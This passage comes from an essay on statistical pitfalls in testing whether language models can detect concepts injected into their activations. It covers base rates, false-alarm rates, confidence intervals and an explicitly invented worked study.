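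The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A trial without an injection has no concept to vary, so unless the experimenter changes the wording, all 100 trials repeat a single prompt, and the 3% bound applies only to that prompt. At a temperature of zero, the 100 answers would be nearly identical and would provide little evidence about anything beyond that one answer.

### When the state is rare

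Even a small false-alarm rate matters if the state being detected is rare. The share of "yes" reports that are correct depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate p:

share correct = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose someone has tampered with a model's activations in one conversation in 1,000. The model detects 20% of these cases and has a false-alarm rate of 3%. In 100,000 conversations, the model reports 20 of the 100 cases of tampering. It also raises 2,997 false alarms in the other 99,900 conversations. Only 20 of its 3,017 reports, or 0.7%, are correct.

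In an experiment with an injection on half the trials, the same hit and false-alarm rates would make 87% of the reports correct.

Improving the hit rate would help little, because the false-alarm rate matters much more. Even if the model detected every case of tampering, only 3.2% of its reports would be correct.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | Share of reports that are correct, with 20% hits |
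|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,997 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 17% |
| 0.02% | about 20 | 50% |

The 3% is the upper bound on the false alarm rate after 100 trials without a false alarm. The true rate could be far lower, so 100 trials can't show whether the model's reports would be nearly all wrong or nearly all right. To show that at least half of them would be correct, the experimenter would need about 15,000 trials without a false alarm.

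A single report doesn't prove tampering, but reports that are usually wrong can still help people decide what to check first. Anyone who checked all 3,017 reported conversations would find 20 cases of tampering, compared with about three in the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

### One invented study, item by item

Suppose a team injects 20 concepts into a model, ten times each, and runs another 50 trials without an injection. The model outputs "yes" after 120 of the 200 injections, and the team announces that the model detects most injected thoughts. The table shows how this claim changes as the team adds items from the standard to its report. All the numbers are invented.

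| Item added | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Yes" after 60% of injections | The model detects most injected thoughts |
| Case counts and response table | 5 false alarms in 50 trials, so 165 of 250 answers are right | The model is right 66% of the time |
| Trivial strategies | Always saying "yes" scores 80% | The model does worse than a fixed answer |
| Sensitivity and bias | d′ = 1.5, c = 0.5 | The model separates the trials well, but its threshold is cautious |
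| Intervals | 95% interval for the hit rate: 44% to 76% | The model may detect fewer than half of injections |
| Prompts and separate data | The team had tried 120 combinations of prompt and setting. With the best one, 200 new concepts give 42% hits and 8% false alarms | The first result was too high |
| Grading | A human reader finds that 8 of the 84 hits were really denials, leaving 38% hits | The model detects a little over a third of injections |
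| Control questions | Injections raise "yes" answers to unrelated questions from 8% to 22% | Nearly half of the effect is not specific to detection |
| Second format | The model picks the altered one of two messages 69% of the time, with the order rotated | A tendency to say "yes" can't explain everything |
| Outside observer | A model that reads only the text scores 50% on both tests | The text doesn't give the answer away |
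| Rival cause | Strange text without an injection gets a "yes" 36% of the time | The model can't reliably tell an injection from strange text |

The interval is wide because the first experiment used only 20 concepts. If the 200 trials were independent, it would run from 53% to 67%. But if half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between concepts, ten trials with one concept provide much less information than single trials with ten concepts. The 200 trials would then provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones.

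The control questions are informative here because, without an injection, the model answered "yes" to them and to the detection question at the same rate, 8%. Injections raised the rate by 30 percentage points on the detection question and 14 on the control questions, a difference of 16 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 25 points for this difference.

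The team could now report that the model's answers depend on injections in a way the text can't explain, but that strange text has almost the same effect. This claim is more modest than the original headline but more favourable than the third, in which the team would have dismissed the model for doing worse than a fixed answer.

### Objections

Small teams may not be able to afford all this, but case counts, response tables, trivial strategies, measures of bias and most intervals need no new model runs. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, computes intervals and significance tests from the results table that evaluation programs already produce, and its developers say it takes under five minutes to install. Human labels cost more, but modest samples can reveal large errors. About 100 right answers from each model would have been enough to show that Cacioli's program missed far more of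 one model's answers than another's. The International Network says it is still unclear which practices evaluators with little money should prioritise. For metacognition tests, the response table is a good place to start, because readers can calculate most of the other scores from it. The additions are expensive, but only claims about introspection need them.

Developers of closed models often hide answer probabilities, so outside researchers miss shifts that are too small to change the answer. To detect these shifts, researchers can ask for graded ratings or choose control questions on which the model is less certain. They should not lower the temperature merely to make the answers more consistent, because Miller shows that this can distort the average score and even increase its variance. In concept-injection studies of closed models, the developer has to perform the injection, so it could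 also publish the probabilities without releasing the model.

Leaderboard operators and buyers want a single number. A study can provide one alongside the response table, ideally using a measure chosen before the researchers see the results. The best choice depends on the purpose. *How to measure metacognition* criticises researchers who prefer measures of sensitivity just because they are free of bias, since that is an advantage only when there is a reason to exclude bias. Someone who has to use a chatbot as it is, for example, will care whether it is overconfident. For comparisons between models, the International Network recommends always using the same grading rules but allowing different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Scores from each model's best prompt measure something different from scores on a shared prompt, so the report should state which kind of prompt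 produced its headline number.

A more basic objection is that no format is neutral. This is a reason to use two formats with different weaknesses, but researchers shouldn't expect equal scores. A gap between the scores would need another explanation only if it clearly differed from the gap predicted by the formulas in the first section.

Agreement between formats doesn't prove that a model recognizes its own writing, because both formats may share a weakness. A model that identifies the better-written text as its own could score well on single texts and on pairs if the other texts are badly written. Adding texts by stronger writers, rather than a third format, would expose this.
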